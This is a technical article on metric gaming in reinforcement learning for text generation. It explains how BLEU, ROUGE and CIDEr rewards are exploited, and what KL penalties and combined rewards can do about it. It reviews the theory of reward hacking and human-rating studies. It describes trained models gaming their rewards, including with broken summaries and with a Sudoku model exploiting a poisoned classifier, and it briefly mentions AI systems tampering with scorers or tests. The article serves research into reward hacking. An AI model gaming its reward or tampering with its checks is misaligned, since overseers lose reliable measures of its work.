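# Metric gaming in reinforcement learning for text generation, and whether several rewards reduce it

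## How reinforcement learning optimises an automatic metric

Researchers usually evaluate computer-generated summaries, translations and image captions with an automatic metric. This is a program that compares the generated text with a reference text, which a person wrote for the same input, and returns a score. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. When the reward is the metric's score, the text generator shifts towards text that scores highly. This often improves the text, but the score can also rise without an improvement in the quality it is supposed to measure, which is called metric gaming. A common remedy is to reward several metrics together, because text that exploits a weakness in one may score badly on another. Whether this works depends on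 what the metrics measure and how training uses their scores.

### What the metrics count

BLEU, a metric introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures n-gram precision, the share of the candidate text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference. The usual version calculates precision for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four values, and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. The original design included two safeguards against easy ways to get a high score. The brevity penalty stops a system from scoring well with two or three safe words, and a repeated word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a reference, so "the the the the" gains little.

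ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries that puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, if the reference is "the council closed the old bridge on Monday" (eight words) and the candidate is "the council on Monday closed the bridge" (seven), the longest common subsequence is "the council closed the bridge" (five). Recall is 5/8 = 0.625, precision is 5/7 ≈ 0.714, and their harmonic mean, the usual ROUGE-L score, is 2 × 5 / (8 + 7) ≈ 0.67.

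A second candidate, "the council opened the old bridge on Monday", matches the same reference in seven of its eight words, in order, so it scores 0.875. That is about 0.2 higher than the first candidate, although the first is true and leaves out only one adjective, while the second says the opposite of what happened.

*CIDEr* (2014) introduced a metric designed for image captioning. It compares a caption with several human captions of the same image. An n-gram gets more weight if people often used it for this image and less if it is common across all the images in the dataset, so "fire hydrant" counts for much more than "a man in a". The score is the average cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between the caption's weighted n-gram counts and those of each human caption.

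All three metrics reward shared wording, so a good paraphrase can score badly. Learned metrics try to avoid this by predicting human judgements. *BLEURT* (2020) starts from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text. It trains BERT further on a large set of synthetic sentence pairs, with signals about both wording and meaning, and then fine-tunes it on human ratings. The paper reports that the synthetic stage made the metric generalise much better. Such a metric can give credit for a paraphrase, but nobody can work out its score by hand, so its mistakes are harder to foresee than the one about the bridge.

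### Why researchers wanted to train on the score itself

A text generator of the kind at issue here produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given an input $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities together define a distribution over whole outputs. In the language of reinforcement learning that distribution is the policy, written $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The standard supervised method makes each token of the reference text $y^*$ as probable as possible, given the reference tokens before it:

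$$L_{\text{ML}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, raised two objections to training a model to predict the next word of human-written text. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the model always continues a correct human prefix during training but has to continue its own output in use. An early mistake therefore puts it in a situation it never met in training, and errors accumulate. The second is that the loss is computed word by word, whereas researchers compare systems by BLEU or ROUGE on the whole text, so a model may reduce its loss without improving its score.

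Ordinary gradient methods cannot train a model on BLEU directly, because they need to know how the score changes when a parameter changes by a tiny amount. BLEU depends only on the chosen words. A tiny change in $\theta$ shifts the probabilities slightly but almost always leaves the chosen words the same, so the score does not change and its gradient is zero. Occasionally the change replaces one word with another, and the score jumps. Neither case gives a direction in which to improve. Learned metrics have the same problem because, although the neural network inside them is differentiable, the step from the policy's probabilities to a definite word is not. Searching every possible text for the best one is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sentences.

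### The policy-gradient update

The way round is to optimise the average score over everything the policy might write. For a fixed input, call the metric's score for an output $r(y)$ and define

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The scores $r(y)$ are fixed numbers. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and they vary smoothly. Because the gradient of $\log p$ equals the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, one can write

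$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} r(y)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a sample can estimate it. The training program draws one output, scores it, and changes the parameters to make that output more probable, in proportion to its score. This algorithm, REINFORCE (1992), is the simplest policy gradient method. It uses only the metric's score, so it works with any metric, whether or not the metric is a good one.

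In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. ROUGE scores are never negative, so every sample gets a push upwards and the differences between good and bad samples show only in the size of the push. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward cures much of this. It does not bias the result, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

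The difference $r(y) - b$ is the advantage. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less.

Ranzato and colleagues estimated the baseline with a small regression model. The search space is so large that REINFORCE, starting from a random policy, almost never produces a sentence worth reinforcing, and they could not get it to converge in a reasonable time. They therefore began with supervised training, then applied reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each sentence, and extended it backwards in steps until it covered the whole sentence. Compared with supervised training alone, this method, called MIXER, raised ROUGE-2 on headline writing from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16.

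On the headline-generation task in the same paper, the supervised model had a BLEU score of 8.16. The model trained to raise BLEU scored 9.32, while the one trained to raise ROUGE-2 scored only 5.80. Ranzato and colleagues took this as a reason to train on whichever metric will be used for testing. The result can equally be read as an early warning, because the two metrics moved in opposite directions even though both count shared n-grams and serve as proxies for headline quality.

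### The self-critical baseline

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced the estimated baseline with something simpler. For each image the model writes two captions. One is a random sample $y^s$. The other, $\hat{y}$, is the greedy output, which takes the most probable word at every step and is what the model would produce in ordinary use. The metric scores both, and the greedy score serves as the baseline:

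$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big( r(y^s) - r(\hat{y}) \big) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Training makes a sample more likely only if it scores higher than the model's current output. This method doesn't require training a second model, and its estimate was less noisy than with a learned baseline, except in the first round of training.

If the greedy output scores 0.40 and the sample 0.55, the advantage is 0.15. The formula has one advantage for the whole output and a sum over all its tokens, so every token in the sample gets the same multiplier. If the sample has a well-chosen noun in the middle, which raised the score, and a stray "with the" at the end, training makes all of these words more probable in their contexts. The push on a token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is the advantage times one minus the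 token's current probability. This is 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 for a token with probability 0.9, and 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1425 for one with probability 0.05. An odd word can therefore get the largest push, because it is improbable.

Such accidents tend to cancel out over many samples. If the stray "with the" lowers the score, samples without it will do better on average, and training will eventually remove it. But this correction depends entirely on the metric. Training does not discourage a fault that leaves the ROUGE score unchanged, and a fault that raises the score slightly will spread. Rennie and colleagues also tried giving each word its own baseline, taken from a greedy completion of the sentence up to that point. This brought no significant further gain on their data, and it would not solve this problem anyway, because the same metric does the scoring.

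Their results made the method popular. The data came from MSCOCO, a collection of images with five human captions each, whose organisers ran a public leaderboard. A combination of four models, trained first on the human captions and then on CIDEr, raised the best CIDEr score on the leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. A smaller experiment is more useful for the broader question. The team trained one of its simpler models separately on CIDEr, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR, an overlap metric that also gives credit for word stems and synonyms. After supervised training alone, the model scored 90.9 on CIDEr, 28.6 on BLEU-4, 52.3 on ROUGE-L and 24.1 on METEOR. The table shows how many points each of these scores changed under each reward.

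| Rewarded metric | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric is highest when it is the reward. Training on CIDEr also raises the other three metrics, while training on METEOR raises METEOR by 1.8 points and lowers the others, CIDEr by more than ten. Rennie and colleagues also tried rewarding several metrics together, but dropped the idea because they could not beat the overall performance of the model trained on CIDEr alone. This first result is discouraging for joint rewards, but the evidence is limited because they say little about how they combined the metrics and judged the outcome by the metrics themselves, not by human ratings.

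### Holding the policy back, and comparing samples in groups

By 2017 researchers were looking for ways to keep the gains and limit the damage. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noted that one can game a metric such as ROUGE, raising it without making a summary more readable or relevant. They added the supervised loss back in:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ML}}$$

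Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the self-critical objective with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means a higher reward. They reasoned that the supervised term trains a language model, which captures fluent wording better than a count of overlaps does. They gave the reinforcement learning loss a weight of $\gamma = 0.9984$. Because $\gamma$ has to compensate for a large difference in magnitude between the two losses, it indicates little about their relative influence. Researchers also use weighted sums to combine several metrics, and those weights are also hard to interpret.

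Later work more often uses a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, describe a code-writing system, PPOCoder, which uses such a penalty to stop the model from straying far from its pre-trained version. The charge on a single output is easy to compute. If training has made some output a hundred times more probable than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the charge is 0.23. A gain of 0.15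 in ROUGE would not pay for that.

The mixed loss pulls the policy towards texts that people wrote, and the KL penalty pulls it towards its own earlier behaviour. Neither measures the quality of a text. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, whether or not the move improves its output. It penalises a hundredfold rise in the probability of an excellent summary as much as the same rise for a bad summary with a high score.

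The baseline has changed since 2016 too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which is now a common choice for training language models, draws a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four outputs score 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.079, so the advantages are roughly −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. As in the self-critical method, all the tokens of an output share its advantage, but GRPO in this form also divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.503 and 0.504 would therefore give the same advantages, although no reader would notice such a spread in the texts. The division turns small differences in a metric into full-sized updates,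 even though one would trust the metric least to track quality when differences are small. Some later variants leave the division out.

### What counts as metric gaming

Researchers in this field used the word "gaming" before reinforcement learning on metrics became common. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which set out the rules of the MSCOCO leaderboard, applies it to sentences that people judge to be poor but that tend to score highly. The leaderboard therefore used CIDEr-D, a version of CIDEr designed to be harder to game, which limits the credit for repeated words and penalises captions whose length differs from that of the references.

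Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr-D as the reward, but their model still learned to exploit it. At first they did not count the end-of-sentence marker as a word, and fragments such as "with a" and "and a" came to dominate the gains in the metric despite both safeguards. Once they counted the marker, an unfinished sentence lost much of its reward, and the problem disappeared. The fix was easy, but someone first had to notice the fragments, which the score did not reveal.

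For a training method, it makes more sense to define gaming as a change than as a property of single sentences. Gaming occurs when the rewarded metric rises without a matching rise in the quality it should measure. This involves no intention, because the update follows the score even when the score diverges from quality. Gaming is also a matter of degree, since a caption model's CIDEr score can rise a lot while its captions improve only a little.

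Gaming differs from overfitting, although the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does worse on new examples than on those it trained on, so scoring it on new inputs exposes the fault. The same test does not expose gaming, because the model has learned a way of scoring well that also works on new inputs. When Paulus and colleagues rewarded ROUGE-L alone, ROUGE rose on test articles that the model had never seen, but human readers found the summaries less readable.

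Tampering is also different from metric gaming. A system that can run code may be able to edit the scoring program, or the tests that decide whether its work passes, and so receive a false score. In metric gaming, the scoring program runs as written and computes the correct score for the text. A summariser that only outputs text cannot edit the scorer's files, but it can still game ROUGE. Restricting access to the scorer is therefore a sensible way to prevent tampering, but it does not prevent metric gaming.

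Detecting gaming requires a held-out measure, a judgement of the text that played no part in the reward. The more this measure has in common with the training metric, the less useful it is. In the MSCOCO table, the model trained on CIDEr also improved on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Its captions may well have improved, but all four metrics compare words with the same human captions, so a trick that works on one may work on the others. The text about the bridge that the council "opened", for example, would score well on both BLEU and ROUGE.

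## Theory of why a metric is gamed and what a second reward changes

Training with a KL penalty has a known optimum, and the formula for it explains how a metric can track quality at first and lose track of it later. For a single input, with the price $\beta$ and the starting model $p_{\text{ref}}$ as before, the best distribution is

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

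where $Z(\lambda)$ is the sum of the numerators over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is a rearrangement. For any policy $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(\lambda) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $p$ equals $p_\lambda$. Control theorists had this result in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts.

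Training multiplies each text's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. $\lambda$ measures how strongly training optimizes the metric. At $\lambda = 0$ the model is unchanged, and a smaller penalty means a larger $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$, training multiplies the odds of a text relative to one scoring 0.1 lower by about 2.7.

### How quality responds to more training

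Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of a text. Differentiating the logarithm of $p_\lambda(y)$ with respect to $\lambda$ gives $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]$, the amount by which the text's score exceeds the current average. The average quality therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q] = \sum_y q(y)\, p_\lambda(y)\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q, r)$$

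This covariance is positive when texts with above-average scores also tend to have above-average quality. The subscript indicates that the covariance is over the texts that the model writes now, at the current $\lambda$. Researchers usually validate a metric by comparing it with human ratings of existing outputs. Even if those outputs come from the starting model, the comparison gives the direction of change only at the start.

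Replacing $q$ with $r$ turns the covariance into a variance, which is never negative. The average metric score therefore rises or stays level whether quality is rising or falling, so its curve does not show when quality starts to fall.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the total change as well. They were studying chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs, but their theorem holds for any bounded property $g$ of a text:

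$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g, e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

Here the covariance is over the starting model's outputs. For small $\lambda$ the right-hand side is close to $\lambda\, \mathrm{Cov}_0(g, r)$, so the ordinary covariance determines the direction. For large $\lambda$ the exponential puts most of the weight on the few texts with the highest scores, and the direction can reverse. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for best-of-N sampling, which draws N texts from an unchanged model and keeps the one that scores highest. So selecting hard enough on the metric will produce gaming even without gradient training.

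### A worked example

Suppose that a model can write only three texts for some input.

| Text | Starting probability | Quality | Metric one | Metric two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Metric one is right that A is better than B but badly wrong about C, which is rare. Rewarding metric one alone gives these results:

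| $\lambda$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average metric one | Average quality | Correlation of metric one with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.680 | 0.020 | 0.470 | 0.612 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 0.415 | 0.517 | 0.068 | 0.517 | 0.639 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 0.378 | 0.116 | 0.506 | 0.729 | 0.449 | −0.79 |

At first, most of the probability moves from B to A, which improves quality. Quality peaks at 0.640 near $\lambda = 3.5$ and drops below its starting value at about $\lambda = 6.1$. C becomes more likely than A when $\lambda$ passes $\ln(0.30/0.02)/(0.9 - 0.6) \approx 9.0$, and in the limit the model writes only C. The correlation reverses because training changes how often the model writes each text, while the texts' scores stay fixed.

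In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) produced the same effect using a trained network as the reward. Their model completed Sudoku grids, and a classifier rewarded it according to its estimate of whether each grid was valid. They planted invalid grids labelled as valid in the classifier's training data. These made up 0.05% of the examples and were the only ones that ended in a 7. The classifier was still 99.3% accurate on test data. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in a 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, while a model trained only on the positive examples got 74.7% right. The team chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, so the experiment doesn't show how typical this result is.

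Text quality can keep rising even when a model optimises an imperfect metric. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) treats a proxy as the sum of the true goal and an error. If both follow normal distributions, the correlation between proxy and goal goes to zero among the cases with the highest proxy values, but the goal itself keeps rising. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful, according to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). The outcome therefore depends on whether the highest scores come mostly from excellent texts or from large errors. These results apply to unbounded quantities, so they are only a rough guide for ROUGE, which cannot exceed 1.

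### Adding a second metric

If the reward is a weighted sum of two metrics, $r = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2$, the covariance splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q, r) = w_1\, \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q, m_1) + w_2\, \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q, m_2)$$

When the first term turns negative, a positive second term can make up for it. Take the mean of the two metrics, which ranks texts in the same order as an equal sum. A then scores 0.70, C 0.55 and B 0.45, so A wins in the limit, and at $\lambda = 10$ the average quality is 0.828 where metric one alone gave 0.449. The weights still matter. C beats A again once metric one has more than twice the weight of metric two, because C leads by 0.3 on metric one and trails by 0.6 on metric two. (Both metrics here use the same scale, which real ones often do not.)

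A weighted sum is still a single proxy because it gives each text one number, so everything above about one metric applies to it. The sum can also do worse than one of its parts. In this example, metric two is an exact rescaling of quality, and rewarding it alone would give 0.859 at $\lambda = 10$, slightly more than rewarding both metrics.

Combining metrics helps when each has a different flaw. If the example also includes a rare text E, with quality 0.1 and scores of 0.2 on metric one and 0.95 on metric two, optimizing metric one alone leads to C and optimizing metric two alone leads to E. Both texts are very poor. A still has the highest mean score, at 0.70, compared with 0.575 for E and 0.55 for C.

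Combining two metrics does not help when both share a flaw. A rare text D, also of quality 0.1, could score 0.85 on both metrics. The sentence about the council that "opened" the bridge is such a text for BLEU and ROUGE. D beats A on each metric, so it beats A under every weighted sum with positive weights. Scoring each text by the lower of its two metrics stops C and E without any choice of weights, since each has a minimum of 0.2 and A has a minimum of 0.6, but D still beats A because its minimum is 0.85.

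The rarer D is at the start, the later it takes over. With a starting probability of 0.001, it overtakes A at about $\lambda = 38$ under the mean and at about $\lambda = 23$ under the minimum, where its lead is larger. A short training run might end before D overtakes A.

The usual formula for averaging errors says the same thing more generally. Suppose that each of $n$ metrics equals quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their mean then has variance

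$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With independent errors ($\rho = 0$), a second metric halves the variance. With $\rho = 0.8$, a second metric removes only 10%, ten metrics remove 18%, and no number of metrics can remove more than 20%. Since BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr use the same references, their errors are probably closer to the second case. Like the covariance, $\rho$ can also change as training shifts the outputs, so two metrics whose errors are unrelated on the starting model's texts may have the same error on the texts that training favours.

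### How closely a combined reward must match quality

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders by average reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth the same to the owner. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, its reward and the owner's are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom, the two are unhackable, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. A second reward can therefore remove the problem completely, at least when the robot either cleans a room or does not.

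This way out is no longer available once policies can be random. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small adjustment of it), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all those policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because the average reward is linear in the probabilities. Suppose metric two gave B a score of 0.55 instead of 0.50, which would still put the three texts in the right order. A policy that writes A 52% of the time and C 48% has an average quality of 0.516, better than the 0.5 from always writing B, but its average on metric two is 0.512, worse than B's 0.55.

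Any weighted sum of metrics is a reward function, so the theorem applies to it too. A stricter rule would accept a change to the policy only if every metric rises. By the theory of linear inequalities, when every small change is possible, this rule protects quality only if quality is a weighted sum of the metrics, with no negative weights, plus a constant. The move from A to D is an example of the rule failing.

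The altered metric two is still harmless in practice, because rewarding it leads to A, the best text. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that we cannot tell from a pair being hackable whether the policy we train does well or badly. The theorem also does not exactly match a real text generator, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible beginnings of a text. It therefore cannot make every small adjustment to its probabilities, and the set of policies it can represent contains no open set.

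Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list of policies has an unhackable reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, which holds only if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line. Neither version gives a method for finding such a reward for summaries or captions, so the result has little practical value.

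### Qualities that no metric covers

In the robot example, the missing room did no harm because it was worth no more than each of the others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the omitted qualities compete with the rewarded ones. In the paper's model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, the proxy depends on only $J < L$ of them, and limited resources mean that raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the resources that maintain it could be used to raise the proxy instead.

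That need not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable. The main theorem adds the conditions that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, whichever $J$ attributes the proxy includes.

One of their examples is a content feed with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being) whose squares can add up to no more than 100. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and it is highest, at 20, when each has a value of 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimising only one gives a utility of 10, optimising two gives 14.1 and optimising three gives 17.3. Each added reward reduces the loss of utility, but some loss remains until all four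 attributes are rewarded.

For text generation, the number of metrics matters less than the number of qualities they cover. Three overlap metrics may measure only one attribute, and adding a fluency score still leaves accuracy unmeasured. A summary with a word limit has to leave out one fact to include another, a trade-off similar to the one the model assumes. In other respects text fits the model less well, because a clearer sentence is often also more accurate, so optimising a metric for clarity can improve accuracy too. The theorem also concerns optimisation that runs to completion, which a KL penalty is meant to prevent.

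Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that a person can keep gaining by changing the proxy during optimisation. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes for which a small increase is worth the most relative to the resources it uses. The proof assumes small steps, no wasted resources and a person who knows these values. Anyone who adjusts metric weights during training would have to estimate those values.

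### What correlation on the starting outputs guarantees

A looser and more practical standard is that training should not leave the model worse than it was before. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as the case where a proxy correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, but a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. In the worked example, quality starts to fall at $\lambda = 3.5$, but reward hacking by this definition occurs only beyond $\lambda = 6.1$.

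They proved a lower bound on the change in quality. If a metric $m$ has correlation $c$ with quality on the starting model's outputs, with standard deviations $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_q$ there, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[q]}{\sigma_q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[m] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[m]}{\sigma_m} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{p(y)^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

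The first term in the brackets is the gain on the metric. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it is smaller when the correlation is stronger. For metric one at $\lambda = 3$, the bound guarantees a gain in quality of at least 0.021, and the actual gain is 0.027. At $\lambda = 10$ the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees a gain. C is then 25 times as probable as under the starting model and accounts for almost all of the $\chi^2$ term. A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that ratio, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising $\chi^2$ instead.

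Their evidence for this recommendation on text is weak, although it is much clearer that some penalty is needed. They trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for true quality. Without a penalty, the larger reward model's score for its text fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the score rose to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for $\chi^2$. The difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs.

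The bound suggests judging a combination of metrics by asking people to rate some of the starting model's outputs and measuring how well the combination correlates with the ratings. In the three-text example, using the mean of the two metrics raises the correlation from 0.56 to 0.92. But this test can miss rare outputs that training later favors. Adding D with a starting probability of 0.001 lowers the correlation only to 0.90, yet unrestrained training on the mean ends up producing D.

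Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do well under the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation. Their bound is tighter. For metric one at $\lambda = 3$ it gives 0.027, which equals the actual gain because no worse case is possible with three texts. It has the same limitation, though, because the correlation does not constrain the true reward on texts the starting policy never produces. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, but moving much probability onto a very rare text makes $\chi^2$ so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

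### Averaging many rewards

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on the mean score of $n$ proxy reward models. It assumes that the models are drawn independently at random and that each text's score, averaged over all possible draws, equals its true reward. If training reaches its KL-penalised optimum, the true reward approaches the best achievable at that penalty as $n$ grows. The gap shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many models roughly halves it.

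The assumption rules out shared flaws. It might roughly hold for reward models that differ only in the random choices made during training, if the human judgements behind them have no consistent bias. But the errors in BLEU and ROUGE are systematic. Both score a text like D too high, so adding more metrics of the same kind will not make the errors cancel. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. Their theorem is good support for averaging out noise, but offers little support for combining standard text metrics.

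### Real training may stop short of the optimum

Most of these results describe the optimum, or the policy that training reaches, not the path to it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-N sampling came close to this maximum, but GRPO and PPO, another common policy-gradient method, gained much less reward at the same divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. A real run may therefore stop well before a rare text such as D becomes common, and it may miss improvements that the formula predicts.

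A second metric can replace one problem with a milder one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad text can delay policy-gradient training even when it does not have the highest reward. If the text scores above the average reward at the start of training, training at first makes it more probable and may stall near it. C is such a text under the mean of the two metrics, because it scores 0.55, which is below A's 0.70 but above the starting average of 0.527.

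## Human ratings of models trained on one metric

Theory does not settle whether real training runs go far enough to lower text quality. Several teams tested this by asking people to rate texts from models trained on a metric, usually alongside texts from the same models before that training. The results range from a sharp fall in readability to a modest improvement.

### Summaries that score higher and read worse

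Paulus and colleagues found the clearest harm when they compared three versions of one summariser on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 300,000 news articles with short summaries. All three versions started with supervised training. The first had no further training, the second was then trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as its only reward, and the third was then trained with the mixed loss, which keeps the supervised objective alongside the reward. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers per summary gave scores from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well the summary captured the article's important parts. The workers did not know which model had written each summary.

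| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward scored highest on both metrics and lowest on both human scales. The damage was mostly to readability, and the usual fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end of the summary.

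One of the published examples concerns the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.00, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed one. It also contains a worse error. According to the reference, Hamilton out-qualified and finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg at every race. The reward-only summary has most of those words but says Button did this. The shared words raise the ROUGE score regardless of whom the sentence is about, as with the council that "opened" the bridge.

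Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. Almost all the summaries then ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed loss did better than supervised training on both human scales, so ROUGE evidently contains some useful information. But the margins are only about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the paper gives no margin of error. The mixed model also kept only 1.4 of the 3.6 ROUGE-L points that the pure reward had added. Neither scale directly measured accuracy. In the example, the mixed model's summary has no fragments, but it nonsensically describes Button as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

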